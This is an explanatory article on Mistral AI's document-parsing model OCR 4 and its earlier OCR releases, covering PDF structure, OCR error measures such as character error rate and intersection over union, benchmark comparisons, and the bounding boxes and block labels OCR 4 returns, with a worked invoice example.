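# Mistral OCR 4, the document AI model released in June 2026

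## How computers turn pages into text

Mistral OCR 4 is an AI model that turns PDFs, scans and office files into structured text. The French company Mistral AI released it on 23 June 2026 and released a successor, OCR 4.1, in July. On 30 September, the company withdrew OCR 4 from its API, the interface that customers' software uses to access its models.

OCR, or optical character recognition, turns an image of text into text that a computer can search and edit. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues, describes attempts going back more than a century. The optophone of 1914 converted printed shapes into tones for a listener to interpret, and by the 1950s dedicated machines matched characters against stored templates. Software such as OCR 4 has a wider job, usually called document parsing, which is to recover a page's text along with its structure, including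 headings, tables, formulas and reading order. Li and colleagues say that everything visible on the page should appear in the output and that every element of the output should be checkable against the image, so a parser can fail by omitting or adding something.

### What a PDF file holds

A PDF exported from a word processor mostly contains letters and their positions, not paragraphs and tables. Adobe introduced the format in 1993 to make a page look the same on every screen and printer, and for that purpose the position of each letter is enough. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) shows the data behind its own title. The "o" is one entry, with its font (Manrope Bold), size (about 24.8) and coordinates. The next letter is another entry, 15.6 units further right at the same height. A program can draw the title from these entries, but nothing in them marks it as a title, or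 even as one word. Similarly, a number in a table cell is stored as digits at certain coordinates, and nothing in those entries connects the digits to the column header above them.

The format can store such connections. According to *PDF Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, accessibility guidance from the web standards body W3C, a PDF can carry a tree of tags for headings, tables and other elements, separate from the visible content. But the software that makes the file has to write those tags. Printer drivers are designed only to produce correct visual output, so a PDF made with one may have no heading tags, and a parser cannot rely on them being there.

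*Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) explains that embedded fonts and missing mappings to Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, can garble extracted text even when the page looks normal on screen. Text can also come out in the wrong order. *Revolutionizing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Enhanced PDF Structure Recognition* (2024) describes a report page with the words "Management Discussion and Analysis" at the top. PyPDF, a free extraction library, put those words on the last line because it follows the order in which the file stores its characters.

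A scan is a picture, even when it is saved as a PDF. It contains no characters or structure, so software has to get all the text from the pixels.

### The older method

The classic approach to scans is a chain of separate steps. One example is Tesseract, an engine that Hewlett-Packard developed between 1984 and 1994 and released as open source in 2005. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) documents each step. The program traces the outlines of connected dark shapes and groups them into blobs. It sorts the blobs into text lines, allowing for pages scanned at an angle, and splits the lines into words by measuring gaps. Gap width can be misleading, as in one of Smith's examples, where the gap inside "11.9%" is about as wide as an ordinary space.

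To recognize letters, the engine compares the features of each blob with stored prototypes. If a word scores badly, the engine cuts the worst blob at a likely joint, such as where an "r" touches an "m", and keeps the cut only if the score improves. A small language component compares the best dictionary word with the best number and a few other candidates. The engine uses the words it recognizes well to train a second classifier, which adapts to the document's fonts, and makes a second pass over the page to retry the words that failed. On four sets of scans from a 1995 accuracy test, the 2007 version got 1.6% to 2.2% of characters wrong.

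None of this rebuilds the page. Older systems do that with hand-written rules, as do some new ones. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a production system that treats the most common font size in a document as body text and anything at least 1.12 times that size as a heading, so if the body is 10 points, a line at 11.2 points becomes a heading. The system removes text that recurs in the margins of more than half the pages, treating it as a running header or footer. It identifies tables by their drawn lines. If there are none, it can look for words that align in columns, and it checks that they aren't two columns of prose. It sends only pages that consist mostly of images to a vision model, which came to 853 of the 10,507 pages in the paper's collection.

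Rules like these take little computing power, and engineers can find out why they fail, but they are brittle. A rule based on font size misses a bold heading set at the same size as the body text. A table finder that looks for drawn lines returns nothing when a table has none. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) gives its software agent a separate instruction for such tables, which is to build them from the page image. Because each step works on the output of the previous one, a region missed early is also missing from every later step.

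### One model that reads the page

The current method replaces most of that chain with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes an image as input and writes text. An encoder converts the page image into a long series of numerical vectors. A connecting layer translates these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes out the page one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the image and the text already written. At first, low resolution limited the method because encoders designed for photographs of scenes worked at 224 to 384 pixels and could miss small characters and thin table lines.

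These models can be small. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, call models of one to four billion parameters the standard way to parse documents. They work at LlamaIndex, which sells a parser that competes with Mistral's, but the survey by Li and colleagues also lists many open models in or near that range. Developers often train small models on the output of a larger one. For olmOCR, Poznanski and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribe about 260,000 pages, then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the transcriptions.

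The output is usually Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a "#" at the start of a line marks a heading. Tables are often in HTML, the markup language of web pages, because Markdown's table notation cannot record that a header cell spans several columns. Formulas are in LaTeX, a notation mathematicians use to type equations.

Some systems give the model the whole page at once, while others first divide it into regions and read each one separately. Dividing the page keeps the outputs short, but a region missed in the first step is never read. Li and colleagues describe Mistral OCR 4 as a single document model that returns Markdown and JSON, a format for structured data, but do not give its parameter count.

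### How each method fails

An old engine that misreads a worn "e" as a "c" produces "rcport", which a reader or a spelling checker will probably notice. The newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but more often write plausible text that differs from the page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested four older engines and thirteen vision-language models on 175 microfilmed pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship. (It covered only models that run locally, so Mistral's API was not included.) Where part of a page was unreadable, most of the vision-language models shown in the paper wrote plausible words, although their instructions gave them a marker for illegible text. Different models wrote different words for the same smudge. The models also added people who were not on the page to lists of names, and swapped one person or country for another in legible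 passages.

A language model has learned which words tend to follow which, and it uses this to fill in text when the image is unclear. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) distinguishes this from another failure, in which the model can read the text but replaces it because the wording is improbable. Misspellings are the typical example. One model in the Uruguayan test corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone, so a user could not rely on it to correct consistently.

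Mistral's models can also invent content. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another LlamaIndex paper, reports that OCR 4.1 wrote out a table of percentages for one page that the document does not contain. One page is not enough to tell how often this happens.

Omissions are harder to notice. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a parser dropping the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a page of environmental, social and governance scores, while keeping the neighbouring labels and all three scores. Large tables are especially prone to omissions because they can exceed what a model can read or write in a single pass. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026) tries to get round this limit by cutting large tables into blocks. In *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents*, Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026)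 found that olmOCR 2 returned less than half of the expected text on 31% of table pages, compared with 3% of other pages.

The model can also get stuck in a loop, writing the same word, line or paragraph over and over. This was the most common failure Poznanski and colleagues encountered while building olmOCR. Software can catch a loop more easily than an invented surname, because a loop makes the output run to the maximum length. Trying again with more randomness in the choice of words often works.

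### Character error rate

The usual measure of reading accuracy is the character error rate, or CER. It compares the output with a reference transcription and counts the fewest single-character changes that separate the two:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of characters the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of characters in the reference. For example, if an invoice line reads "Total: 4,200 EUR" (16 characters including spaces) and the system returns "Tota1: 4,20 EURO", it has substituted the digit 1 for the letter l, deleted a zero and inserted an O. The CER is (1 + 1 + 1)/16, or about 19%.

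The rate can go above 100%. A loop that adds 40 characters to that line gives 40/16, or 250%, and a few such pages can distort an average. In the test by Alsubhi and colleagues, the open model PaddleOCR-VL had a median CER of 12.4% and a mean of 63.4%. Capping each page's rate at 100% lowered the mean to 26.0%. (A Google model, not human transcribers, produced the reference text, so these figures strictly measure agreement with that model.) The best median in the Uruguayan test was 1.72%, against 11.86% for Tesseract, but the model that achieved it had a mean of 11.17% because it read most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few. Comparisons between systems should therefore include both the median and the mean.

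A deeper weakness is that CER gives every character the same weight. If the system writes a semicolon for the colon in "Total: 4,200 EUR", the CER is 1/16. The CER is also 1/16 if it writes 4,700 for 4,200, which makes the total 500 euros too high. On a page of 3,000 characters, that wrong digit would add about 0.03 percentage points to the CER.

### The right number in the wrong column

CER can also miss an error completely. Suppose an invoice contains this table:

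| Description | Charge | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Printer paper | 1,200.00 | |
| Returned toner | | 450.00 |

The customer owes 750.00. If a parser reads every character correctly but drops the empty cell in the last row, 450.00 moves left into the "Charge" column. Accounting software that adds up the columns will then calculate a balance of 1,650.00.

The character error rate (CER) of this output is zero. Evaluators commonly remove table markup and collapse extra spaces before they count errors, as Gardella and colleagues and Alsubhi and colleagues both did, and this makes the correct table and the wrong one identical strings of characters. The step keeps systems from losing points for harmless differences in formatting, but it also means that a low CER is no evidence that the tables are right. A person skimming the result may also miss the error because, as Rangapur and colleagues point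 out, a table with a value under the wrong header still looks well formed.

### What companies do with the output

The simplest use is search, which lets staff find a contract by a phrase in it once the text of a scanned archive is indexed. In form and invoice processing, software extracts fields such as the supplier, date and total and passes them to an accounting or claims system, often without anyone reading the page again.

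A third use is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document collection. The system that Ali and colleagues built splits the parser's Markdown into passages along the document's own headings, keeping tables intact, and turns each passage into a vector that represents its meaning. It also turns the question into a vector and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. In a test with 25,050 questions generated from the pages, the right source came first 68.6% of the time and was among the first ten 92.8% of the time. The system can split the text only along headings that the parser recovered, and if the parser skipped a table row, no passage contains that row and better retrieval cannot recover it.

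## March to December 2025: Mistral's first three OCR models

### Mistral OCR, March 2025

Mistral AI released its first OCR model on 6 March 2025 as mistral-ocr-2503, where the digits stand for the year and month. It converted images and PDFs to Markdown, extracting the figures and placing them between the paragraphs where they belonged. Mistral also made it the default document reader in Le Chat, its chatbot. In the launch announcement, *Mistral OCR* (2025), the company said the model could process up to 2,000 pages a minute on a single node (roughly, one server) and was more accurate than systems from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

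Mistral supported the accuracy claim mainly with results from an internal test set of publications and PDFs from the web. Its model scored 94.89 overall, ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at 90.23 and Microsoft's Azure OCR at 89.52. Its lead was widest in mathematics, where it scored 94.29 and the runner-up 89.11. In a second comparison, it scored 99.02 on multilingual text by "fuzzy match", which gives credit for near matches, but it had scored only 89.55 on multilingual documents in the first test. Mistral did not explain the difference, and outsiders could not investigate it because Mistral kept the test set private.

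Reducto, a competitor, tested the model the same day on 1,000 documents that included handwriting, checkboxes and complex layouts. Its *Mistral OCR vs. Gemini Flash 2.0* reported 45.3% accuracy for Mistral's model and 80.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Mistral's own results, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about six points lower than Mistral's model. Reducto attributed much of the shortfall to the model often treating large areas of complex pages as pictures and returning them as images with no text. On a page of brokerage research, the model returned the first table as an image, then transcribed its contents under the second table's headers. On a military medical form, it read two ticked boxes as unticked. Mistral described its own test set as "text-only", so it may have contained few pages where the model could mistake text for a picture. Neither company had released its test documents.

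OmniAI, which sells its own document software, published a test on 28 March with open data and methods. Each system turned 1,000 documents into text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the text to fill in a JSON form. The score was the share of values that matched the correct answers. In OmniAI's *The best open source OCR models* (2025), Mistral's model scored 72.2%, slightly behind two general-purpose Qwen models at about 75%. Given a perfect transcription, GPT-4o filled in about 99% of the values correctly, so nearly all the lost points came from the reading step.

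Mistral's 94.89 and OmniAI's 72.2% could both be accurate. A page can match its reference closely and still have a wrong digit in several fields, and each of those fields gets no credit when the test is to fill in a form. For a company that processes invoices or claims, OmniAI's measure is closer to the job.

### OCR 2 and annotations, May 2025

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) dates OCR 2 (mistral-ocr-2505) to 22 May 2025, but Google Cloud's *Mistral OCR (25.05)* lists a release date of 14 May. Mistral released OCR 2 with annotations, which return information in a JSON format that the customer defines.

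One type of annotation describes the pictures in a document. The OCR model finds the charts and figures, and a separate vision-language model examines each one. In an example from Mistral AI's *Annotations*, the customer's format has fields for an image type, a short description and a summary, and the vision-language model identifies a scatter plot and explains what its two panels compare. The other type, document annotation, extracts fields from the whole document, such as the vendor and the total on an invoice.

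For document annotation of PDFs and images, Mistral converts every page into an image and sends the images to the vision-language model with the customer's format, without using the OCR output. The invoice total in the JSON and the total in the Markdown therefore come from separate readings of the page and can differ. For Word and PowerPoint files, Mistral runs the OCR first and sends the text. Document annotation at first accepted no more than eight pages, but Mistral removed that limit in January 2026.

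Mistral sold the OCR model and the annotations together as Document AI. The company claimed more than 99% accuracy and support for over 40 languages, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Document AI extracts text from documents and notes with high accuracy*, which did not say which test produced the accuracy figure.

The following March, *DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026) reported an outside test of OCR 2 on 500 handwritten samples, in which the model got 8.7% of characters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got 8.0% wrong when the prompt told it to expect handwriting and 17.5% when it did not. Some of the reference text looks unreliable, so small differences on this dataset mean little. In one sample the "ground truth" reads "uyto my cormaycryents" and the prediction reads "unto my commandments", so either someone swapped the labels or the reference is wrong.

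### OCR 3, December 2025

Mistral announced OCR 3 (mistral-ocr-2512) on 17 December 2025, though its changelog dates the release to 18 December. The model could return tables in HTML as well as Markdown. In a sample from Mistral AI's *Document AI OCR processor*, a results table from a machine-learning paper has most of its method names above two columns, "Pre T" and "Post T", and the HTML makes each of those names span both columns. Without this, the output would not show which method the second column belongs to.

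When a customer asked for HTML, OCR 3 returned the tables in a separate list and left only a placeholder, such as "tbl-3.html", where each table had been in the page's text. It could also put headers and footers in separate fields, though by default they stayed in the main text, and it returned a list of the page's hyperlinks.

In *Introducing Mistral OCR 3* (2025), Mistral claimed a 74% win rate over OCR 2 on forms, scanned documents, complex tables and handwriting. A win rate measures how often one model's output was better, not how much better, so a model with this rate could still fail badly in some of the comparisons it didn't win. Mistral did not say in the announcement who or what judged the outputs.

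Mistral also built new internal test sets from customers' documents. It described them as harder than the old ones, so OCR 3's scores are not comparable with those from March. According to the tutorial site PyImageSearch, Mistral's figures put OCR 3 at 88.9% on handwriting, against 78.2% for Azure, and at 96.6% on tables, against 84.8% for Amazon's Textract. OCR 3 cost $2 per 1,000 pages, twice as much as its predecessors.

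### Two scores on the same benchmark

OmniDocBench is a public benchmark that combines scores for text, tables and formulas into a single number out of 100. Two outside groups reported results for OCR 3, and they were more than five points apart. CodeSOTA's *Mistral OCR 3*, from a website that publishes AI benchmark results, gives 79.75 for a run on 19 December 2025. *Falcon Perception* (2026), by Dahou, Narayan and colleagues, gives 85.20. (The paper introduces a small OCR model that competes with Mistral's.)

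CodeSOTA tested all 1,355 pages in the benchmark, while *Falcon Perception* left out the Chinese ones. The two also seem to have scored formulas differently. CodeSOTA names CDM, the benchmark's usual formula measure, in its description of the total, but the only formula result it lists is an edit distance, the kind of count used to calculate the character error rate. Using that edit distance in place of CDM gives a total of about 79.7.

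The table below breaks down both scores, with edit distances converted so that higher is better.

| Part of the score | CodeSOTA | *Falcon Perception* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90.1 | 94.7 | 4.6 |
| Tables | 70.9 | 76.1 | 5.2 |
| Formulas | 78.2 (edit distance) | 84.3 (CDM) | 6.1 |
| Overall | 79.75 | 85.20 | 5.45 |

The Chinese pages probably account for most of the difference in text scores. CodeSOTA found 94% text accuracy in English and 86% in Chinese, and the English figure is close to the 94.7 in the other test. The Chinese pages may also account for some of the difference in table scores, but CodeSOTA gives no table scores by language. The formula scores are not comparable, because edit distance lowers the score when a model writes the same formula in another valid way. If the two formula scores had been equal, the overall gap would have been about two points smaller.

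Both groups placed OCR 3 well behind the open model PaddleOCR-VL, which scored 92.86 in CodeSOTA's comparison and 91.76 in *Falcon Perception*. That paper ranks OCR 3 last of seven systems in this comparison, but second of nine on olmOCR-bench, with 81.7% against 82.0% for the leader, Chandra. olmOCR-bench checks whether particular facts about a page are right, such as whether a table cell is under the correct header, and ignores small formatting differences. OmniDocBench compares whole tables, many of them more complex, and can deduct points for a table that looks right but uses different HTML. OCR 3's ranking therefore depended heavily on whether a test checked individual facts or the full structure.

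Accuracy also depended on the type of document. In CodeSOTA's run, text accuracy was 97.9% on academic papers and 67.0% on newspapers, whose columns and section breaks make the reading order hard to follow. On the old scans in olmOCR-bench, OCR 3 passed 48.8% of the checks, and no system in the comparison reached 50%.

### The DISCO study: was OCR 3 worse than OCR 2?

Neither OmniDocBench result shows whether OCR 3 was an improvement, because neither group reported a score for OCR 2. Benkirane and colleagues, who work at Parexel AI Labs, part of a company that runs clinical trials, compared the two versions directly. They used samples from three public datasets:

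- DocVQA, with 500 questions about single pages of scanned forms, letters, receipts and reports
- InfographicVQA, with 500 questions about infographics
- DUDE, with 404 questions about documents of several pages, such as invoices, financial reports and scientific papers

They first checked whether each OCR model's text contained the correct answer, character for character. They then gave the text to GPT-5 mini, asked it the question and checked whether its reply contained the correct answer. The table shows the results in per cent. Those for the second test come from the most detailed of their three prompts.

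| Dataset | Answer in text, OCR 2 | Answer in text, OCR 3 | Correct reply, OCR 2 | Correct reply, OCR 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 84.8 | 61.5 | 79.4 | 57.9 |
| InfographicVQA | 35.7 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 34.5 |
| DUDE | 46.8 | 39.1 | 56.2 | 57.9 |

Benkirane and colleagues concluded that OCR 3 was "a clear regression" and advised customers to prefer version 2505 until Mistral fixed the problems. The evidence for a regression is strong on DocVQA but much weaker elsewhere. They calculated that 500 samples are enough to reliably detect differences of 7 to 9 points between systems. The gaps on infographics are smaller, and the 7.7-point gap in DUDE's text is borderline. On DUDE questions, OCR 3 was slightly ahead with two of the three prompts. Both versions were weak on infographics compared with Azure, whose text contained about 75% of the answers.

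The DocVQA result is hard to reconcile with Mistral's claim, because forms and scans are among the documents on which Mistral said OCR 3 had improved most. But the two tests used different pages and measures. Mistral used business documents from its customers, while DocVQA's pages are scans of varying quality from an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. The DocVQA test searched for one short answer, which reveals little about the rest of the page. Mistral reported a win rate, which gives little indication of how bad the losses were. OCR 3 could have produced better text on most pages and still lost large parts of the text on a minority of them.

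The settings might also explain the drop. Benkirane and colleagues do not report which API options they used for OCR 3. If they asked for tables separately and passed on only the page text, GPT-5 mini would have received placeholders instead of tables, and every answer inside a table would have been missing. OCR 2 did not have this option. Or OCR 3 may have returned parts of the scanned forms as pictures, as Reducto had seen with the first model. The published figures cannot distinguish these explanations from a real decline in reading quality, so customers deciding whether to upgrade had good reason to test both versions on their own documents first.

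### What customers still lacked in early 2026

CodeSOTA also ran OCR 3 on OCRBench v2, a broader benchmark, where it scored zero on tasks that require a model to locate text in an image. The API returned coordinates for the pictures it cut out of a page, but it returned the text as one long Markdown string without coordinates, so reading the text more accurately would not have raised the score. If an insurer extracted an amount from a scanned claim, for example, its software could not highlight the amount on the scan, and an employee checking it had to search the page.

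The output also contained little information about what each passage was. Markdown marks headings and tables, but it has no standard notation for a signature, a caption or a note in the margin. To check whether someone had signed a contract, software had to infer it from the surrounding words or send the page to another model.

Mistral's release notes for the three 2025 models also did not list confidence scores, which estimate how likely the model is to have read something correctly. A digit guessed from a smudge looked the same in the Markdown as one read from clear print. To catch errors, a company had to check every page or choose which pages to check without help from the model.

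## June 2026: bounding boxes and block labels in OCR 4's output

Mistral released OCR 4 on 23 June 2026 under the identifier mistral-ocr-4-0. It pointed the alias mistral-ocr-latest at the new model the same day, so customers who used the alias switched without changing their code. The main new feature was that OCR 4 could return a bounding box for each block, giving the coordinates of the rectangle the block occupies on the page. A block is one unit of a page, such as a paragraph, title, table or signature. OCR 4 could also label each block by type and return confidence scores for pages and individual words.

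In the launch post, Mistral called bounding boxes its most-requested capability. Microsoft resells the model, and its Azure catalogue entry, *mistral-ocr-4-0*, describes the boxes as "table stakes for competing in the enterprise OCR market".

### What a customer sends

A request specifies a model and a document, which can be a public web address, an uploaded file or the file's contents encoded in the request. Mistral AI's API documentation lists PDFs, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, OpenDocument text, e-books, LaTeX and the common image formats as supported inputs. An uploaded file can be up to 1,000 pages long and 50 MB in size. Microsoft's catalogue lists only PDFs and images, so a company that buys the model there may have to convert its Word files first.

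Customers can limit a request to certain pages, using either a list of numbers or, since OCR 4, a range written as text, such as "0,2-4". Page numbering starts at zero, so this range selects the first, third, fourth and fifth pages, and a program that passes on printed page numbers will get the wrong ones.

To get blocks, the customer sets the include_blocks parameter to true, though Mistral's own publications conflict on whether this is necessary. According to the launch post, every request "always returns" the text, boxes, block types and confidence scores. But in its changelog entry for the same day, Mistral said the API returns blocks when the customer turns the parameter on. The API documentation matches the changelog. Opper, an outside company that passes requests on to Mistral, also states in its service guide, *OCR*, that blocks and confidence scores "are only present when requested".

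The launch post is therefore wrong about the API, though it may be right about what the model computes internally. Customers who switched to OCR 4 without changing their requests still got Markdown without text coordinates. Older models also accept the parameter but return an empty list instead of an error. A program that receives no blocks should check which model processed the request before treating the page as blank.

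### What comes back

The response still contains each page's Markdown. The blocks come in a separate list, in reading order, so most of the text appears twice. Each block has a type, four coordinates (top_left_x, top_left_y, bottom_right_x and bottom_right_y) and its content. The type is one of 13 labels:

| Label | What the block contains |
|---|---|
| text | A paragraph of body text |
| title | The document's title or a section heading |
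| list | A bulleted or numbered list |
| table | A table, with a reference to its entry in the list of tables if the customer asked for tables separately |
| image | A picture or chart, with a reference to its entry in the list of images |
| equation | A formula |
| caption | The caption of a figure or table |
| code | Program code |
| references | A bibliography |
| aside_text | A sidebar, callout or note in the margin |
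| header | A page header |
| footer | A page footer |
| signature | A signature, with the name if it is legible |

The labels are fairly coarse. "Title" covers headings at every level, so a program has to get a heading's level from the "#" signs in the Markdown. There is no label for a checkbox, a form field, a stamp or a footnote. A caption block has no field identifying its figure, so a program has to match the two by order and position.

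The coordinates run from the top left corner of the page. Mistral's sample page is 1,700 units wide and 2,200 high at 200 dots per inch, which is a US Letter sheet in pixels. To draw on the original PDF, a program has to convert these numbers, because PDFs measure in points (72 to the inch) and normally count upwards from the bottom left corner. For this sheet, which is 612 by 792 points, the conversion is:

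x (PDF) = 0.36 × x

y (PDF) = 792 − 0.36 × y

Opper's sample response lists a page as 612 by 792, which is the same sheet measured in points. Reading the dimensions from each response is therefore safer than assuming 200 dots per inch.

Mistral seems to have assembled its sample response with blocks by hand. It combines the title from the first page of a research paper with a figure from the second page, and the two boxes overlap. The sample therefore shows the format but not how accurately the model places boxes. It also names OCR 4.1 as the model, because Mistral has updated the documentation since the release, but the basic format is the same. Mistral's model cards, *OCR 4.0* and *OCR 4.1*, both describe paragraph-level boxes and structural labels, and the second adds confidence scores for each block.

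### An invoice, block by block

Suppose a company sends in a one-page invoice of the same size as Mistral's sample page. In simplified form, and with invented coordinates, the blocks might look like this:

| | Label | Top left (x, y) | Bottom right (x, y) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | header | 120, 80 | 1580, 140 | The supplier's name and address |
| 2 | title | 120, 220 | 640, 290 | Invoice 2071 |
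| 3 | text | 120, 340 | 760, 500 | Customer 558, order of 3 June |
| 4 | table | 120, 580 | 1580, 900 | Printer paper, charge of 1,200.00; returned toner, credit of 450.00 |
| 5 | text | 120, 960 | 1580, 1080 | Amount due: 750.00. Please pay within 30 days. |
| 6 | signature | 120, 1700 | 620, 1840 | (empty) |
| 7 | footer | 120, 2080 | 1580, 2120 | Page 1 of 1 |

An employee asks the company's chat assistant how much the company owes on this invoice. The search system finds block 5, and a language model answers "750.00" from its text. Because the program stored the page number and coordinates with the text, it can show the scan with a rectangle around the sentence, and the employee can quickly check the amount against the original. The employee still has to read the number on the scan, because the rectangle only marks the location OCR 4 reported for the text, and OCR 4 may have misread it.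 If OCR 4 had made the sentence up, the rectangle would probably contain blank paper or different words.

This works less well for the toner credit because the whole table is one block. The rectangle surrounds all of it, so the employee has to find the row. That takes little effort on a two-line invoice, but more on a bank statement with sixty lines.

To redact the signature, the program looks for blocks labeled as signatures, converts their coordinates and paints over the rectangle. It must also delete the name from the block's content and the Markdown, since the model transcribes legible signatures. If the PDF has a text layer, the program must remove the characters under the rectangle too, or anyone can select and copy them. A signature that the model misses or labels as an image stays visible, so a person still needs to check the pages of sensitive documents.

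Microsoft suggests another use for the signature label, which is to fill in a true-or-false field for whether a document has a signature. Block 6 contains no text because the handwriting is illegible, so the program has to check whether a signature block exists, regardless of whether it contains text. Mistral describes the label only as "a signature region" and does not explain whether an unsigned line above "Authorized by" would also get it. If it would, the program would count an unsigned contract as signed, so a company should try the check on unsigned documents first.

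The labels also help split the text into units for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the invoice, the program can discard the header and footer, start a new unit at each title, and keep the whole table in the same unit as the amount due. In a research paper, it can leave out the bibliography, which otherwise matches many searches without answering them, and keep a sidebar from interrupting a paragraph. The system that Ali and colleagues describe already does part of this by splitting at Markdown headings. The blocks mainly add the ability to filter by type and to keep a page location with every unit.

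Developers may have to build this themselves, even with Mistral's software. According to the launch post, OCR 4 supplies "citation-ready" input to the company's open-source search framework. But the framework's overview page, *Search Toolkit*, lists splitting by characters, tokens, Markdown structure or separators, and does not mention block labels. A more detailed guide, *Document extractors*, mentions the use_bounding_blocks setting only in a note about tables. The guide's sample passage includes the positions of its first and last characters in the text, but no bounding box.

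The same guide describes a cheaper option, in which the framework first extracts a PDF's existing text on the customer's computer and sends the file to OCR only if this yields fewer than 200 characters per page on average. The local extractor returns no bounding boxes, so a scanned contract could have highlighted citations while one exported from Word would not. The test also measures only the amount of text, so a PDF whose fonts lack a mapping to Unicode can pass it and enter the search index as gibberish.

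### Paragraphs, lines and words

OCR 4 has no setting for boxes smaller than a block. It can return a confidence score for each word, but it locates the word by its character offset in the Markdown, not by its position on the page.

Paragraph boxes are enough to show a reader the source of an answer, split a document into passages, or black out a whole signature or table. They are too large to redact one name within a paragraph, because blacking out the box would also hide the text around the name. They also can't support a searchable scan, which places invisible text exactly over the printed words so that a reader can select them. Line boxes narrow a highlight to the right line, and word boxes allow all of these uses. A company that needs word boxes can also run an older engine that returns them, such as Tesseract, and match its words to OCR 4's blocks. The two engines will sometimes read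 a word differently, so the program needs a rule for those cases.

Large boxes have an advantage for search because a paragraph is a more useful unit than a line. A program that starts from line boxes has to work out which lines belong together, and on a page with several columns it can easily join the wrong ones.

### Measuring whether a box is right

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that the predicted box shares with the correct one by the total area that the two cover together:

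IoU = area of overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − area of overlap)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *Granite Docling V2* (2026), a report on another document model, lists IoU among the rewards used in training.

The signature on the invoice is 500 pixels wide and 140 high, so its correct box has an area of 70,000 square pixels. If the model places the box 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 450 × 140, or 63,000, and the IoU is 63,000/77,000, or 0.82. If the model instead leaves a margin of 50 pixels on every side, its box has an area of 600 × 240, or 144,000, and the IoU is only 0.49. The second box is still much better for redaction because it hides the whole signature, while the first leaves a quarter of an inch showing.

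Benchmarks often count a box as correct if its IoU is above a set threshold. They then calculate an F1 score, which combines the share of returned boxes that are correct with the share of reference boxes the model found. The choice of threshold can change the ranking. *GroundAnything* (2026) tested models on DocLayNet, a public set of pages on which people marked the regions. One of the paper's own models scored 68.38 overall, behind the best result of 85.78, but at the strict threshold of 0.95 it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 37.78 to 34.93.

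IoU also depends on what counts as one box. If a paragraph has five equal lines, a box around the whole paragraph covers all the text, but its IoU with each line is about 0.2, ignoring the gaps between lines. A test that uses line boxes would count all five lines as missed.

### The 48-page study

Alsubhi and colleagues encountered this problem in October 2026. Besides the reading test described earlier, they had five systems, none of them Mistral's, mark the lines of text on 48 pages (34 in English, 8 in Arabic and 6 in French). The pages included receipts, forms, handwriting and curved photographs.

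They put the results for each page side by side and graded them by eye rather than using IoU. "Good" meant tight, well-placed boxes around almost all the text. "Usable" meant the system had found most of the text but some boxes were loose, merged, broken up or spurious. "Poor" meant it had missed a lot of text or badly misplaced its boxes.

| System | Good | Usable | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Document AI | 47 | 1 | 0 |
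| Surya | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 19 | 1 |
| Tesseract | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 6 | 24 | 18 |

(Google's Document AI has no connection to the Mistral product of the same name.)

Gemini found the text on 47 of the 48 pages, but its grades were much lower than Surya's because it often drew one box around a paragraph or a table cell with several lines. On a second, automatic measure, Gemini scored 0.795 and Surya 0.796. This measure checks how much of the page's ink lies inside the boxes and how much of the boxes' area contains ink, regardless of the number of boxes. Qwen3-VL had a more serious problem. It was graded Poor on 12 of the 14 Arabic and French pages, so it often failed to locate the text at all.

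The grades come from a single review process, and the paper does not document whether the reviewers knew which system had drawn which boxes. With only 48 pages, the gap between Gemini and Tesseract is too small to mean much. The gap between Gemini and the two leaders is large enough to be meaningful, and the explanation for it is convincing because the automatic measure supports it. Alsubhi and colleagues recommend that future tests score both lines and paragraphs.

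OCR 4 would probably have lost grades in this test for the same reason as Gemini, since it returns paragraph boxes by design. That would not have shown whether it places them well. For a company that needs lines, the study's more practical result is that Surya took a median of 0.16 seconds per page to find them, so running it alongside OCR 4 would add little time. (Larger companies need a commercial licence for it.)

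Mistral published no accuracy figures for boxes or labels in its launch post. The benchmarks there measure the text and structure of the output, or which output people preferred. A full test would have to cover more than IoU, because a perfectly placed box around the signature on the invoice is of no use to the redaction program if its label is "image". According to Rangapur and colleagues, the "visual grounding" part of the benchmark ParseBench scores whether a system has located each block, labelled it correctly and matched it to its content. They left this part out because their own parser, released in November 2026, returned no boxes. The successor to ParseBench, by Doulcet and colleagues, makes visual grounding one of six equally weighted parts, and its reference data has a box for every word.

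### Document AI

Some customers want fields that their accounting software can import, such as the supplier, date and total, rather than blocks or Markdown. For them, Mistral sells Document AI, a layer on top of the OCR model that costs more per page. It uses the same API, and customers turn it on by adding a schema that lists the fields to fill in and the type of value each one takes.

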